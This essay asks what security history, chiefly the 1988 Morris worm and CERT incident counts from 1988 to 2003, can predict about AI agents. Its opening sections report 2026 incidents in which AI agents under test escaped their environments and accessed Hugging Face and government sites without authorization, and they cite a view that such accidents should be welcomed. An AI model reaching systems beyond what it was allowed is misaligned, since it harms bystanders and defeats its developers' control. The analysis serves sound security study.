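# What security incidents in earlier computing transitions can and cannot predict about AI agents

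## The claim that security failures are a normal cost of new technology

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. While a chatbot answers a question about a faulty website, an agent can read the site's code, rewrite it, run the tests and put the new version online.

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI's agents also reached websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government health statistics portal. One common reply to the alarm was that the internet, the Windows PC and the web were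 also insecure at first and suffered break-ins, yet people kept using them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a think-tank commentary, makes this case at length and concludes that society should "even welcome" such incidents because people can learn from them. An undated essay, *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies*, argues more generally that PCs, email, websites, messaging and search each began with little protection and gained it as attacks increased, and that AI should follow the same path.

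People draw different lessons from this history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the world may have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks and scams, because people will do far more good than harm with AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants no incidents at all, yet he also argues from precedent. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026) reports his comparison with the early consumer internet, when visiting a website could infect a PC. Browsers then began to run websites in isolation from the rest of the computer, and Huang says agents need the same isolation. If the past can support both tolerance and zero tolerance, the choice between them must depend on some other premise.

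### Three claims in one

A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or configuration that permits unauthorized access or use. In October 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. It let an attacker take control of the computer behind a website (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the systems that install it, so sites that had not installed the PHP patch remained vulnerable. A security incident is one or more related events in which a person or program accesses, uses, alters or disables a computer system without authorization. The PHP flaw would lead to an incident only if someone exploited it.

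The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Five break-ins a year among 1,000 connected computers make a rate of 0.005 per computer per year, and the rate stays the same if both numbers double. Severity is how much harm one incident does, measured in money, systems or people affected. A week-long hospital network outage is more severe than one hijacked email account. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. For example, someone predicting next winter's snowfall might use the last thirty winters.

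With these terms, the reply from history comes apart into three claims:

1. Incidents will occur.
2. Their total cost will be bearable next to the benefits.
3. Institutions will learn fast enough to keep the worst incidents in bounds.

A record of break-ins in every earlier technology is enough to support the first, and hardly anyone disputes it. For AI agents, there was also more direct evidence. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already pointed to models capable of this kind of attack.

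The inevitability of accidents does not settle whether society should accept them. The Foundation for American Innovation commentary takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that complex systems produce accidents even under flawless management. Perrow wanted readers to conclude that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. The commentary accepts his premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, on the ground that society can decide that the accidents cost less than rebuilding the technology from scratch. Choosing between these conclusions requires comparing the two costs, and the commentary estimates neither. The summer's incidents supply only a little of the missing evidence. The damage that Hugging Face disclosed was limited, according to Scientific American, but a single incident is weak evidence about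 the total cost.

The third claim is about speed, and on this the same commentary is much less reassuring than its title. It describes about 15 years of institution-building before the internet had a working, if patchy, system for responding to incidents, then warns that AI will not allow anything like two decades. This comes close to conceding that institutions may learn too slowly for AI, even though, by its account, history shows that they do learn.

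A better argument for the third claim comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a 2025 essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they proposed treating AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies spread over decades because firms, laws and habits change slowly, and the delay gives institutions time to respond. One of their examples is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs such as automatic trading halts. Regulators did learn from it, but they had time to do so because the market recovered most of its losses within the hour.

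The agents that reached Hugging Face in 2026 were still being tested, which counts against the 2025 essay's claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI and that the pace of progress inside laboratories therefore matters less. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still defend one part of their view, with some justification, because the bad behavior came to light and caused an uproar while agents were still far from doing serious harm and poor at hiding their traces. Institutions learn from such early warnings, but slow adoption does not determine whether companies will change their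 conduct in response. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, makes the related objection that the original argument jumps from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies.

*Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Altman accepts lesser harms but rejects catastrophic risks and loss of control. This view is coherent, but it works only if something keeps the lesser harms from growing into the greater ones.

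### Two meanings of "expected cost"

Commentators often call security failures an expected cost of progress, and the phrase has two meanings. In everyday speech people expect a cost when they see it coming. In statistics the expected cost is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two can come far apart. A homeowner does not expect a fire this year, yet if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and a fire would do $300,000 of damage, the expected cost is $300. Conversely, someone can foresee a hack with complete confidence and have no idea what it will cost. Barry's analysis shows that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. The second claim needs the statistical kind of expectation, which for security incidents is

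expected loss = exposure × incident rate × mean severity

Exposure might be the number of agents in use over a year, and mean severity might be the average loss per incident. The figures below are invented round numbers. From the first year to the later one, the incident rate halves while the number of agents grows tenfold.

| | First year | Later year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in use | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
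| Incidents per agent per year | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Incidents | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean severity | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $50 million |
| Benefit, at $100 per agent | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Loss as a share of benefit | 10% | 5% |

An engineer can truthfully report that agents have become twice as safe. An insurer can truthfully report that losses have risen fivefold. For the second claim the last row matters most, and it has improved, so a rising count of incidents does not refute the claim any more than a falling rate proves it. (The last row also adds everyone together. Hugging Face paid part of the cost of a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, and a favorable ratio for society is little comfort to a bystander.)

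Most of the good news in the table depends on mean severity staying constant. Suppose the agents of the later year are more capable and have access to more valuable systems, so mean severity rises tenfold, to $50,000. The expected loss is then $500 million, half of the benefit, even though the rate has still halved. Mean severity is also the hardest of the three terms to estimate from experience, especially when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total.

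The formula doesn't cover the third claim either. Ten thousand incidents that cost $5,000 each have the same total cost as one $50 million incident. Insurance and routine maintenance can handle the small incidents, but the large one may need an emergency response that nobody has built yet.

### When a past case is a guide

AI agents have too short a record to fill in the three terms, so people use evidence from older technologies. This is sound to the extent that the same causes operate in both cases. Similarities in the stories, such as a careless experimenter, a surprised victim and a worried government, are of almost no use in forecasting.

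A short blog post, *Agentic AI Security*, makes the strongest version of this claim, which is that to predict the security of agents, "we only need to look to the past". That is too strong, but the post argues for it in a testable way. It uses the example of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 because systems trusted one another, exposed their services to the network and checked identities weakly. The post finds the same conditions (trust, connectivity and the ability to execute instructions) among the agents that enthusiasts now run at home and in offices, but says a worm would need more connected agents than existed when the post appeared. If there are eventually enough connected agents and no worm appears, the post is wrong about the causes.

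Knowing what caused earlier incidents also helps show which historical figures apply to AI agents. Sabin (2026) points out in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents do not need new ways of attacking the internet, since they can use the ones humans already use, only faster. If that is right, old records of how slowly organizations install patches still apply, because the same neglected machines are the targets, but old records of how long attackers took to exploit a flaw do not, because agents work faster. In Scientific American, Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, makes a similar distinction, calling OpenAI's testing "totally normal" but saying that the models have become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. The testing practice therefore has plenty of precedents, but looking only at the practice would miss the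 change in the models.

Comparisons with earlier incidents also need to account for how many people were exposed. Azhar (2026) observes in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that the internet of 1988 belonged largely to universities and the military and did not reach most businesses and households. Even a perfect account of the damage the Morris worm did would describe a network that few people depended on.

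Huang's browser comparison partly passes the test. Browsers and agents share a cause of security failures, which is that untrusted material from outside can act on the rest of the machine. The remedy of running the program in a container may work less well for agents. A web page can do most of its work without access to the computer's files, but an agent that answers email or updates software needs such access to be useful. A container limits the damage to whatever the agent has permission to access, which can be a great deal for a useful agent.

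The formal version of this reasoning is reference class forecasting, which goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people predict badly when they think only about the details of the case at hand, and advised starting from the distribution of outcomes in similar past cases and then adjusting. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) applied the method to the cost of transport projects. Rail projects had overrun their budgets by about 45% on average and roads by about 20%, so a planner who classed a new tramline with roads would start with a forecast overrun about 25 percentage points too low. The right class is much less obvious for agents. The Hugging Face incident belongs among software tests that went wrong, intrusions by capable attackers, and programs that escaped their makers' control, and each class would give a different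 estimate of how often such incidents happen and how severe they are.

### Which cases get remembered

Selection distorts any list of precedents, partly because people remember the dramatic cases. The think-tank commentary, Azhar's newsletter and the blog post on agents all cite the Morris worm. A list made up of famous disasters will overstate how often incidents occur and how bad they usually are.

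The other problem skews the list in the opposite direction, because technologies that people abandon as unsafe drop out of it. *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* lists only technologies that people still use. It notes that spam and fraud would have destroyed email's usefulness had its security not improved, and in that case email would be missing from the list. Adobe's Flash Player, which once ran video and games on much of the web, is missing. Browser makers spent years restricting Flash, partly because of its security flaws, and Adobe ended support in 2020. A list of survivors makes it look as though institutions always learn in time. There is no reason to think that the two distortions cancel out.

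A partial remedy is to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. One such rule is to include every major computing transition since 1988 that let strangers reach a large new group of machines, users or data over a network. This rule selects the early internet, Windows PCs, web applications, smartphones, cloud services and connected devices such as home cameras. Smartphones are the most valuable case to include, because their feared epidemic of malicious software stayed small and a list drawn from memory would probably omit them.

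The rule does less to correct for survivorship bias. All six technologies are still in use, so they can show how rates and losses changed in technologies that lasted, but not how often a technology fails to last. The six cases also overlap, since the Windows worms traveled over the internet and many connected devices rely on cloud services, so the effective sample size is less than six. Flyvbjerg had hundreds of finished projects to work with.

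## The Morris worm of 1988

The oldest precedent is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released onto the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. It copied itself from computer to computer without further human action, and by morning it was running at most of the major research centers in the United States.

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the internet of the time as a research network that joined more than 500 smaller networks and 60,000 computers. No organization managed the whole network. Each site handled its own security, often through a researcher who did the job part-time. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing weak passwords, and using a feature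 that let people move between machines without retyping a password. It could run on only two makes of computer, which limited its reach.

### Why it copied itself so often

Morris declined to talk to the commission that Cornell appointed to investigate. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) describes how the commission reconstructed events from his computer account, telephone records and interviews with people at Cornell and Harvard. Comer (1989) passed on its findings to an internet newsgroup in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. The commission concluded that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely and probably did not mean it to destroy data. It found no evidence that he wanted the worm to multiply out of control.

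The code supports the same conclusion. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, notes that the worm contained no instructions to damage anything, though these would have been easy to add, and no way to stop it once it was released. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the worm, objected to people claiming to know more about Morris's motives than the code showed. The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 nevertheless described his goal in innocent terms, as demonstrating how weak network security was.

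Morris had tried to limit the number of copies on each machine. When two copies detected each other, one chosen at random was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, and Spafford thinks this was probably the main reason machines filled up with copies. According to the appeals court, Morris expected administrators to fake the presence of a copy to keep real ones out, and he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have skipped the check.

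Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who were on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that took the worm apart, put more of the blame on bugs in the check itself in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. Copies that arrived within seconds of each other could fail to make contact, and a copy that lost the toss went on guessing passwords for a while before it quit. On a busy machine, the replies could also come too late to count. So each extra copy slowed the machine down, which let more copies survive. At the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting for one machine's processor rose to 100 within about an hour, when fewer than 10 was normal. Princeton's main machine crashed when its number reached 68.

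The same mistake exposed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that people noticed it because it spread much faster than its author expected. A version with a working check might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so the quick detection is poor evidence that anyone was keeping watch.

### Containment by people who knew each other

Administrators coordinated the defense through phone calls and mailing lists. Just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic of the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a first patch and a way to stop the worm from assembling itself on new machines. Spafford's machines were so slow that he could not read the message at first. He thought the hardware was faulty and asked for a restart. Once he had read the message, he forwarded it to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had heard nothing about the worm. That group grew into a mailing list of over 300. Teams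 at MIT and Berkeley worked through the next night to translate the worm's machine code into readable code. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening.

Eichin and Rochlis concluded that the "old boy network" had worked. Participants in the National Computer Security Center's post-mortem the following Tuesday gave that network almost all of the credit.

The network of experts who responded to the worm worked best for its own members. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no expert on the affected software, and its researchers received conflicting instructions and could not tell which to trust. Other administrators learned about the worm from television or the newspaper. Even members of the network had trouble verifying each other's identities. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered needed some convincing that the callers had not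 released the worm.

Many sites disconnected from the network or turned off their mail, which also kept them from receiving fixes. Among the delayed messages was an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. Andy Sudduth of Harvard had posted it at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, after a call from Morris, and it took well over 24 hours to get through. The Cornell commission judged that Morris made only minimal efforts to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility.

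### The guess behind "6,000 machines"

Many accounts state that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the internet. The number dates from Thursday night, when two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 machines and that perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Some journalists explained that they had applied MIT's rate to the whole network, but others reported at least 6,000 infected machines without saying how they got the number.

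The programmer and investor Paul Graham, who was a graduate student at Harvard and knew Morris well, gives a similar account. In *The Submarine*, an essay on how public relations shapes the news, Graham (2005) recalls being there when the figure "was cooked up". He adds that nobody knows the true number, because restarting the machines to remove the worm destroyed all traces of it. Graham remembers the 60,000 as a guess too, but that number was sounder because it came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before.

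The sum also assumes that MIT was typical, but sites varied widely. At SRI, a research institute in California, between a third and a half of some 120 machines had the worm. At the University of Pennsylvania, none of the machines it attacked was susceptible. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also comes to fewer than 3,000. But Eichin and Rochlis quote an early message from Stanford saying that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, of which there were apparently about 2,500. If that was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infected machines. The Cornell commission said only that the total was "surely in the thousands". The evidence supports a range of perhaps 1,000 to 6,000, or roughly 2% to 10% of the network.

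The damage estimates are even less certain. GAO gives a range of $100,000 to $10 million, which later accounts often credit to GAO itself, but it came from the same Harvard researcher. The low end is almost certainly wrong, because NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000. A computer security industry association claimed about $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". Most of the loss was staff time and computer time, so any estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to that time. The worm may have cost anywhere from less than a hundredth to a fifth of federal funding for the internet, which a 1987 estimate put at about $50 million.

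The best-known number in this debate, "up to 6,000" infected computers, is a guess about one university scaled up to the whole network. GAO's summary repeats the number well before the passage that explains where it came from. The figure is good enough only for an order of magnitude.

### CERT and the slow spread of incident response

DARPA, the Defense Department research agency that sponsored the internet, responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, on what CERT's first director called a handshake agreement. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history of incident response from 1989 to 2005, describes how small the team was. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December, less than five weeks after the worm, and the first call came that night. By the end of the first week, the team had four part-time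 staff. Some of the early staff had no experience of computer security. An electrical engineer, later joined by the director's administrative assistant, answered the phone and passed the details to specialists. By mid-1989 CERT had a center with five staff and over 100 experts on call, but it had no authority to compel anyone to act.

Other break-ins that autumn illustrate the problems CERT faced. In October, before the worm, Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. In November and December, soon after the worm, intruders used that flaw to enter computers at Livermore and at Mitre, a research corporation. Mitre had patched many of its machines but not the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched what it could and was waiting for a manufacturer's patch for the rest. Spafford credits a break-in of this kind on 29 November with prompting DARPA to create CERT, although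 GAO dates the founding to mid-November.

A response network beyond CERT took much longer to build. In 1989 a worm called WANK, short for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected machines on a different network around the world. Several teams analyzed it separately, and small errors kept them from seeing that they all had the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed an alliance that became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. In March 1993, five of its 21 teams were from outside the United States, all of them European. Australian universities started a team that month with very little money, after their government had refused to fund one. Japan and Korea joined FIRST in 1998, followed by the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010.

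Slayton and Clarke treat trust as central to this history. The early responders shared sensitive information with people they knew, which stopped working once the people asking were strangers, many of them employed by competing companies. FIRST had to introduce nominations and votes to decide whom to admit, and European teams later set up their own accreditation system because they found FIRST's insufficient. Some of the resulting arrangements became global, but many remained regional. The Foundation for American Innovation's figure of about 15 years for a working but patchy system fits this record well. If the time went into building trust among strangers, faster computers would not have shortened it much.

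### Whether Morris had done a service

If the worm led to CERT, Morris may have helped the internet. Some people argued at the time that he deserved a reward and that the careless manufacturers and administrators deserved the punishment. Their criticism of the manufacturers had some merit. Several people had told Berkeley about the dangerous setting in its mail program, but the next release still had it switched on.

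The Cornell commission disagreed, replying that the weaknesses of Unix were already well known, that the publicity was an accidental by-product, and that society does not excuse burglary because it makes people think about security. Spafford compared blaming the worm's victims to blaming someone whose house an arsonist has burned down for not building it out of fireproof metal. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since an incident can do some good without making the conduct behind it acceptable. The same distinction applies to the suggestion that society should welcome accidents with AI agents. It is also unclear how much good the worm did. Spafford wrote about it again years later in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, whose title reflects his view that its lessons had not been learned.

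According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the commission thought the worm was neither a work of genius nor the act of a criminal. A federal jury disagreed on the second point and convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO had doubted whether the act would fit, because nobody had yet used it against a worm and it did not define basic terms such as "access". The judge fined Morris $10,050, put him on probation for three years and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to cause any loss. Under that rule, a break-in that does far more damage than its author intended is still a crime.

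### What the case can test

The worm is useful evidence about accidents. A skilled insider with legitimate access to the network ran what was probably an experiment, misjudged how fast the worm would multiply, and lost control of it within hours. People who compare the worm with the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 have this resemblance in mind.

The worm is much weaker evidence about how bad an accident can get. Eichin and Rochlis recall that the stakes were so low that some reporters seemed disappointed not to find large numbers of banks and companies that would be upset on Monday morning. More importantly, the worm destroyed no files because Morris had not written it to destroy any. Experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. The mild outcome therefore reflects Morris's intentions more than the strength of the internet's defenses,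 and it does not support the claim that institutions limit how bad the worst incidents get.

Nor can a single event supply an incident rate. That takes a count over many years, which CERT soon began to keep.

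## What incident reports showed as the internet grew, 1988 to 2003

CERT published the number of incidents reported to it each year from 1988 to 2003. The count was 6 in the last weeks of 1988, 132 in 1989 and 2,412 in 1995. It changed little over the next two years, then rose to 9,859 in 1999 and 137,529 in 2003. About 85% of the 319,992 incidents in the series were reported in its last three years.

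The internet was growing very fast as these numbers rose, and CERT defined an incident loosely enough to affect the trend. The numbers alone therefore don't show that the internet became rapidly more dangerous.

### What CERT counted

CERT, later named the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), counted each incident as one, whatever its size. An incident could involve one site or thousands and could go on for more than a year, according to a footnote in CERT/CC's 1996 file *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*. (A site is an organization's network, such as a university's.) Howard (1997) studied CERT's records in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* and found that more than 60% of incidents involved just two sites, the attacker's and the victim's. The largest involved more than 1,500.

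CERT/CC stopped publishing its count of reported incidents in 2004. It explained that automated tools had made attacks so common that such counts "provide little information" about their scope and impact. The definition of an incident had also become hard to apply, because staff could defensibly record one program's attacks on computers around the world as a single incident or as many thousands.

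### Howard's reconstruction of the records

CERT promised confidentiality to sites that asked it for help, so most public knowledge of internet break-ins was anecdotal. Howard, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, got access to CERT's files. The records up to May 1992 were an archive of more than 10,000 messages in order of arrival. He read them all and sorted them into incidents by matching site names, methods and attackers. After May 1992, CERT kept a summary of each report, but two sites that reported the same intruder might each get a summary, so he merged those.

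He ended up with 4,567 incidents. Removing 268 false alarms left 4,299 for the study. The summaries from the spring of 1993 to the summer of 1994 were incomplete, and he had no time to go back to the original messages for the more than 1,400 incidents they covered.

Howard's count is lower than CERT's probably mostly because he merged reports of the same incident from different sites. For 1995, CERT published a count of 2,412, while Howard worked with "approximately 1,200". He had reconstructed 1,277 incidents for that year and removed 109 false alarms, leaving 1,168, so false alarms account for less than a tenth of the gap. In 1990 the two counts were almost equal, at 252 for CERT and 258 for Howard. By 1995 CERT's had risen almost tenfold and Howard's about fivefold, so growth looks about twice as large in the published counts as it does after merging.

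To classify the incidents, he separated attacks from incidents. An attack is one attempt at unauthorized access or use, whether or not it succeeds. An incident is a group of attacks linked by their attackers, sites, techniques and timing. His taxonomy treats an attack as a sequence in which an attacker uses a tool to gain access, the access produces a result such as stolen information or a disabled computer, and the result serves an objective such as money or status. The records covered tools, access and results far better than attackers and objectives. They described the attackers in only 35 incidents and the objectives in 56. CERT's staff were there to help with emergencies, and they wrote down less once an incident was under control.

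The table below compares growth in the main categories from 1989 to 1995 with growth in the number of hosts (computers connected to the internet).

| Type of incident | Incidents | Share | Growth compared with hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in with full control of a computer | 1,189 | 27.7% | about 19% slower |
| Break-in to an ordinary user account | 1,034 | 24.1% | about 11% slower |
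| Failed attempt at access | 1,618 | 37.6% | about 17% slower |
| Unauthorized use | 458 | 10.7% | about 9% faster |

Unauthorized use covers abuse that required no break-in, such as forging the sender of an email or storing pirated software on a public server. It also includes denial of service, making a computer or network unusable for others. Denial-of-service incidents, including break-ins in which intruders also used such methods, grew about 50% a year faster than the number of hosts. That was the one trend that worried him, though it rested on only 143 incidents in seven years.

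So break-ins were becoming rarer for each computer. This is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks. The trend lines explained only 11% to 24% of the variation in the four categories. The result also depends on dividing by hosts. When Howard divided instead by domains (each roughly one organization's named part of the internet), break-ins with full control grew about 36% faster than the internet, and the trend line fitted much better. He attributed this to the average domain getting smaller, as companies with a few computers came online alongside universities with thousands. Both calculations are correct. Dividing by hosts is right for someone worried about one computer, but domains are closer to the right unit for an organization, which is how CERT tracked incidents.

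### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

All of this concerns incidents that were reported to CERT. To estimate how many were not, Howard needed to know how often people report an attack, and he found two experiments in which the US military had attacked its own computers.

From 1992 to 1995, testers at the Defense Information Systems Agency made 38,000 attacks on military systems. Nearly two thirds succeeded. Staff noticed 988 of the successful attacks and reported 267, or about 1 in 140 of all attacks made. In January 1995, an Air Force team attacked 1,248 computers at 15 bases, and staff there reported 156 of the attacks, or 1 in 8. Possible reasons for the difference include stricter reporting rules at the bases. The defense agency also had a potential conflict of interest, since a larger perceived threat might bring it more funding.

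An incident usually consists of many attacks, and a report of any one of them brings the whole incident to light. Suppose the chance that someone reports a given attack is p. The chance that nobody reports it is 1 − p. If an incident has a attacks and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them go unreported is (1 − p)^a, so the probability that CERT hears about the incident is 1 − (1 − p)^a. Dividing the known incidents by this probability gives the estimate:

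total = reported ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^a)

If each attack had a 1 in 140 chance of being reported to CERT, the chance that CERT would miss an incident of 10 attacks was (139/140)^10, or about 0.931. CERT would then hear of only 6.9% of incidents, and 1,200 reports would imply about 17,350 incidents in 1995. With 1,000 attacks per incident, CERT would hear of nearly all of them, and the total would stay at about 1,200. Howard thought 100 attacks was a reasonable average, which gives about 2,345 incidents. The estimate varies fourteenfold depending on the average number of attacks per incident, which nobody had measured.

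Using an average also pushes the estimate down. If half of all incidents had 1 attack and the other half had 199, the average would still be 100, but CERT would hear of 0.7% of the small ones and 76% of the large ones, or 38% overall. The estimated total would then be about 3,130 incidents instead of 2,345. He partly dealt with this by estimating the number of attacks separately for each incident, which gave between 2,500 and 15,800 incidents for 1995 with the lower reporting rate. One organization, which he called Site A, had reported every incident to CERT, and scaling its experience up to the whole internet gave his highest estimate, 16,800 to 22,800.

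By the same reasoning, large incidents should rarely stay hidden. He put the chance that CERT had missed any given severe incident at 4% or less. This estimate assumes that hidden incidents resemble known ones, which may not be true when the intruders are skilled. During one severe incident in 1995, the attackers disguised where their traffic came from, and the CERT staff who handled it suspected they were seeing only the "tip of the iceberg".

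Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, turned the estimates into odds that users could understand. A typical site had at most about one incident a year, and a typical host at most about one in 45 years. The second figure matches a simple calculation from his highest estimate. At an average of 6.5 sites each, 22,800 incidents would affect about 149,000 sites, and 6.6 million hosts divided by 149,000 is about 45. This calculation counts only one affected host per site, but intruders who got into a network often went on to other machines in it. "At most" is therefore too strong, although the true figure would still have seemed reassuring.

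### Incidents per computer

His study ends in 1995, but anyone can extend the rate by dividing CERT's published counts by the number of hosts. The host numbers come from the Internet Domain Survey. Its researchers searched the internet's directory of names and addresses, usually twice a year.

| Year | Incidents | Hosts in July | Incidents per 100,000 hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | 132 | 130,000 | 102 |
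| 1995 | 2,412 | 6.6 million | 36 |
| 1998 | 3,734 | 36.7 million | 10 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | about 202 million | 68 |

The rate falls by nine tenths and then climbs most of the way back. The host counts need checking before we interpret this, because the survey changed its method between the second row and the third. In July 1997 the researchers could download address lists for only 75% of the domains they found, because many organizations had begun to block such requests. They switched to a different technique in January 1998. *About the Internet Domain Survey*, by ISC, the consortium that ran the survey, cautions against comparing the two series directly, but it describes how the researchers scaled up the old counts to allow for the missing domains. The scaled count for 1995 is 8.2 million hosts, which lowers that year's rate from 36 to 29.

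There is no count for July 2003, so the last row uses the midpoint between 172 million in January 2003 and 233 million in January 2004. Internet News' *50 Million Web Sites Served, And Counting* also gives the January 2004 figure. The rate would be 80 using the January 2003 count and 59 using the January 2004 count. None of these corrections removes the fall or the rise.

From 1991 to 1994 the rate of reported incidents hardly changed, at roughly 70 to 80 per 100,000 hosts. Almost all of the later fall took place between 1994 and 1997, when the number of hosts grew at least sixfold and CERT's count barely moved. When growth in the count began to slow in 1995, CERT/CC gave three explanations: other response teams were taking many of the reports, experienced sites were dealing with repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognizing when separate reports concerned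 the same intruder. Much of the apparent improvement in security may therefore have come from changes in how incidents were reported and counted.

The 1989 figure is also doubtful. Howard found only 59 incidents for that year, less than half of CERT's count, and suspected that few people had yet heard of CERT. His number would lower the 1989 rate from 102 to 45, making 2003 the worse year. The count rose about a thousandfold between those years, but we cannot tell from the data whether the average computer became more or less likely to suffer an incident. The rise after 1998 is more certain. The rate increased every year, reaching 18 in 1999, 42 in 2001 and 68 in 2003.

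### Why the forecast failed

In his 1998 paper, Howard concluded that "simple and reasonable security precautions should be sufficient for most Internet users". He estimated that an intruder would gain full control of a given host about once in 540 years, while a hard disk would fail about once in 75 years. He argued that internet users should accept some risk for the sake of convenience, as shopkeepers sensibly do when they forgo the armed guards and physical barriers that could prevent robbery.

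This was a fair reading of the records. Most incidents were a nuisance. Among the denial-of-service cases, only one intruder erased an entire hard disk, after discovering that someone was watching him.

The records were a poor basis for forecasts because they were incomplete. The taxonomy had a category called "autonomous agent", meaning a program that chooses its own targets. The term predates AI agents and covers worms and viruses, which follow fixed instructions. Howard found 7 such incidents among the 4,299, 2 involving worms and 5 involving viruses. A forecaster who used that as a base rate would have expected about one a year. Howard's 1998 paper suggests the number was low because people who had trouble with viruses discussed them on a separate mailing list. He recommended antivirus software for offices with networks of PCs, but he saw no sign in CERT's records that internet users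 in general needed it.

CERT was created after a worm disrupted the whole internet, and Howard also found it odd that nothing comparable happened in the following seven years. The methods that had worked in early denial-of-service incidents still worked in later ones, so nobody had fixed the underlying weaknesses. He could think of two explanations, that attackers had lacked the motivation or that the internet was not vulnerable to a large attack. The second was wrong, and the first was probably right. Conversations with Thomas Longstaff of CERT had already suggested to him that denial-of-service incidents were becoming more frequent and severe in 1996 and 1997.

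His estimates rest on the same assumption about attackers. To estimate how many attacks an incident might contain, he assumed three attackers, each making five attacks a day, three days a week. That is a sensible model of people typing commands or starting programs by hand, and it assumes that human effort limits the number of attacks. A worm needs no further human effort once someone has released it, so the limit becomes the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. In its annual report for 2003, later reissued, CERT/CC (2017) chose two worms as examples of the year's most serious intruder activity.

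The basic precautions in the 1998 paper also did not suit the new kind of attack. They consist of backups, a good password, correct file permissions and several uses of encryption, but not installing patches. A strong password does little to protect a computer if a worm can enter through a software flaw, and a backup helps only after the attack.

His rates were probably about right for the intrusions he studied, but they gave no information about a kind of attack that had hardly started. More years of the same records would not have helped until the attacks changed. Anyone who calculates an incident rate for AI agents faces the same difficulty. If nearly all of the reports concern agents that a person set to work on a particular task, a falling rate would be weak evidence about agents that spread or choose victims without a person directing them.

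Attacks may not have increased as much as reports of them did. When the count more than doubled in 2001, Chad Dougherty of CERT attributed the increase to greater awareness of "what constitutes an incident", as quoted in Datamation's *steep rise in net viruses software security flaws*. The following year, after CERT had logged another 43,136 incidents in six months, a representative gave IT World Canada much the same explanation.

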